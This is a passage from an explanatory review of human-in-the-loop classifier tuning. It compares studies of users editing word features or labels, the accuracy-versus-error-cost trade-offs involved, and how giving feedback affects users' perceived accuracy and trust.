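Suppose the program tracks ten words, including "goalie", which hasn't appeared in any training message. Together, the ten words occur 40 times in the hockey messages and 40 times in the baseball messages. Each word starts with one imaginary occurrence in each class, so "goalie" has a probability of 1/50 in both and has no effect on the decision. If a user raises its imaginary occurrences in hockey to 11, its probability there becomes 11/60, about nine times as high as in baseball. The classifier can then use "goalie" to identify hockey messages, even though the word never appeared in training.

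Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people half an hour to make a classifier sort messages as accurately as possible, starting from ten sorted messages. Forty people used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version in which they could only label messages.

| Average | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labeled | 47 | 182 |
| Final F1 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Gain in F1 per action | 0.34 points | 0.16 points |
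| F1 when the model used every word in the labeled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

People who could edit words did better with less feedback, and they scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked. But both versions used only a small set of words that the program or the user selected. When the researchers later trained models on every word in the labeled messages, the 182 labels were more useful than the edits. For the same number of actions, though, the group that could only label messages never did better than the group that could edit words.

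Wu and colleagues object that EluciDebug had no separate development set, so its users could overfit the data that the researchers used to measure success. Both groups' scores may therefore be somewhat too high. Overfitting probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the groups, but the group that could edit words had more ways to overfit.

### New information or a reaction to the display

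Differences in what people contributed help reconcile these results. Das and colleagues' participants supplied words and phrases from their general knowledge and had no scores to react to. Users of EluciDebug added an average of 34.5 words to a model that had started with 10. The practitioners in Wu and colleagues' study could only remove words from a list that the program had already selected as informative, and keeping a word like "awful" adds no information that a model can't learn from 400 reviews.

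The studies also differ in how much data the model had before anyone intervened. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues tested how much this matters in two experiments of 180 people each, again using the task of separating hockey messages from baseball ones. The model had trained on 16 messages in the first experiment and 200 in the second. One third of the participants corrected or confirmed the labels of 20 messages, another third named the three most useful words in each message, and the rest gave no feedback. The researchers applied the feedback after the session, so nobody could adjust their answers to its effects.

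| Accuracy on 796 test messages | Before feedback | After labels | After words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on 16 messages | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Model trained on 200 messages | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

The same amount of work improved the weak model by 7 to 10 points and the strong one by about 1. This fits Wu and colleagues' simulations, where edits helped on average only when data were scarce. Unlike in those simulations, the model with more data did not get worse, perhaps because participants were supplying words and labels and weren't trying to raise a score.

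Scarce data can't be the whole explanation, since Daee and colleagues' participants improved a model that had trained on 500 reviews. However, the model had 824 words and phrases to learn about, and it hadn't learned from the reviews that some obvious ones were relevant. It gave "recommend" only a 0.16 probability of being relevant, while people who hadn't seen this estimate gave it 0.84.

No study has varied the type of contribution and the amount of data together, so their separate effects remain uncertain. The distinction is still useful to someone tuning a trade-off. A judgment such as "a missed cancer is seven times as bad as a false alarm" adds information that the labels don't contain. A person who decides on this ratio before looking at the results can't overfit to them. If they instead click on a confusion matrix until it looks right, the result reflects both their preference and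 chance patterns in those cases. A builder could reduce this problem by estimating the person's ratio on one set of cases and setting the threshold on another.

### More accurate, or closer to what the person wants

Tuning can improve a classifier by reducing the number of errors it makes or by changing which errors it makes to suit the person who uses it. A classifier that suits its user better can still make more errors overall. Suppose a developer tests a cancer classifier on 1,000 new patients before and after a doctor tunes it.

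| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 20 | 12 |
| False alarms | 60 | 110 |
| Accuracy | 92.0% | 87.8% |
| Total cost if a miss counts as 5 false alarms | 160 | 170 |
| Total cost if a miss counts as 10 false alarms | 260 | 230 |

Tuning lowered accuracy, but it was worthwhile if the doctor thinks a missed cancer is more than 6.25 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who measured only accuracy would conclude that the doctor had made the classifier worse.

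The studies by Wu, Daee, Das, Kulesza, Smith-Renner and their colleagues all measured the first kind of improvement. The researchers chose the goal and scored the models by accuracy, F1 or squared error. Participants had no reason to accept more of one error to avoid another. The results therefore show when human feedback makes predictions more accurate, but give little evidence about whether people end up with the balance of errors they want. The experiment with comment filters came closer to testing this, because each filter had to match its own user's labels, but it also used standard scores that apply the same balance to every user.

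To measure the second kind of improvement, a researcher would first have to find out the person's cost ratio, then compare the total cost of the original and tuned classifiers on cases used neither to find that ratio nor to tune the classifier. A blind comparison on new cases, like the one in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, would be simpler, but it would need to include enough of the rare errors. In the example, the whole benefit comes from eight patients in a thousand, so a sample of 100 would contain about one of them.

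### Can people tell whether the model improved?

Outside an experiment, people often have no test set and rely on their impression of whether the model is getting better. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, tested how giving feedback affects that impression. They showed people 90 photographs in three rounds, with boxes around what a program had supposedly identified as human faces. The researchers had actually drawn the boxes themselves and included errors in 18 photographs.

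Some participants corrected the boxes and believed the program learned from their corrections between rounds. The others only said whether each result was right or wrong. In both groups, the program's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. After each round, participants estimated how accurate the program had been.

Among the 153 people in the analysis, those who gave feedback judged the program less accurate (F(1,147) = 6.99, p < 0.01) and trusted it less than those who didn't. The effect on perceived accuracy was small, accounting for about 3.5% of the variation in how far the estimates were from the truth, and didn't depend on whether the program was improving. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected people to trust a program more if it seemed to respond to their corrections. They suggest that fixing a mistake makes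 it more memorable than just noticing it, or that people found the extra work annoying, but they didn't test either explanation.

Participants could tell which way accuracy was moving. Those who saw it rise rated the change much more positively than those who saw no change, and giving feedback made no significant difference to these ratings. They were worse at judging the cause. The program did not use anyone's feedback, but people whose program improved agreed more strongly that it was using their feedback correctly than people whose program stayed the same. Someone whose classifier improves for another reason, such as an easier batch of cases, could similarly credit their own tuning.

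Smith-Renner and colleagues found that, with the weak model, people who named useful words rated its accuracy lower than people who gave no feedback, in line with Honeycutt and colleagues' result. But the people who named words also trusted the model more, and both kinds of feedback reduced frustration. With the strong model, feedback had no significant effect on perceived accuracy, and asking for words without explaining the model's decisions lowered trust.

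The two studies may disagree about trust because participants answered at different points. Honeycutt and colleagues' participants had already seen the supposed results of their corrections. Smith-Renner and colleagues told participants that the model would use their feedback later, so their trust may have partly reflected improvement they expected. About three quarters of those who suggested words for the weak model correctly expected it to improve.

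However, nearly half of those who gave the weak model no feedback still expected it to do better on the next set of messages. Some assumed it would learn from its mistakes by itself, and one participant in the second experiment thought the machine was gaining consciousness. A user's confidence that a model is improving is therefore poor evidence that their tuning has worked.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, cited by Honeycutt and colleagues, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This is consistent with the lower accuracy ratings, since people may prefer a model they can correct because they have noticed its mistakes. Their willingness to use it doesn't show that their changes improve the forecasts.

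The changes that participants noticed in the face detection task were also much larger than most tuning produces. Accuracy rose or fell by 20 percentage points, or six photographs in each round of 30. The best feedback on Smith-Renner and colleagues' strong model raised its accuracy from 94.4% to 95.8%, a gain of less than half a message in 30. Someone who tested the two versions on different messages would need to check about 3,700 per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. For the weak model's improvement from 76.5% to 86.2%, about 250 per version would be enough.
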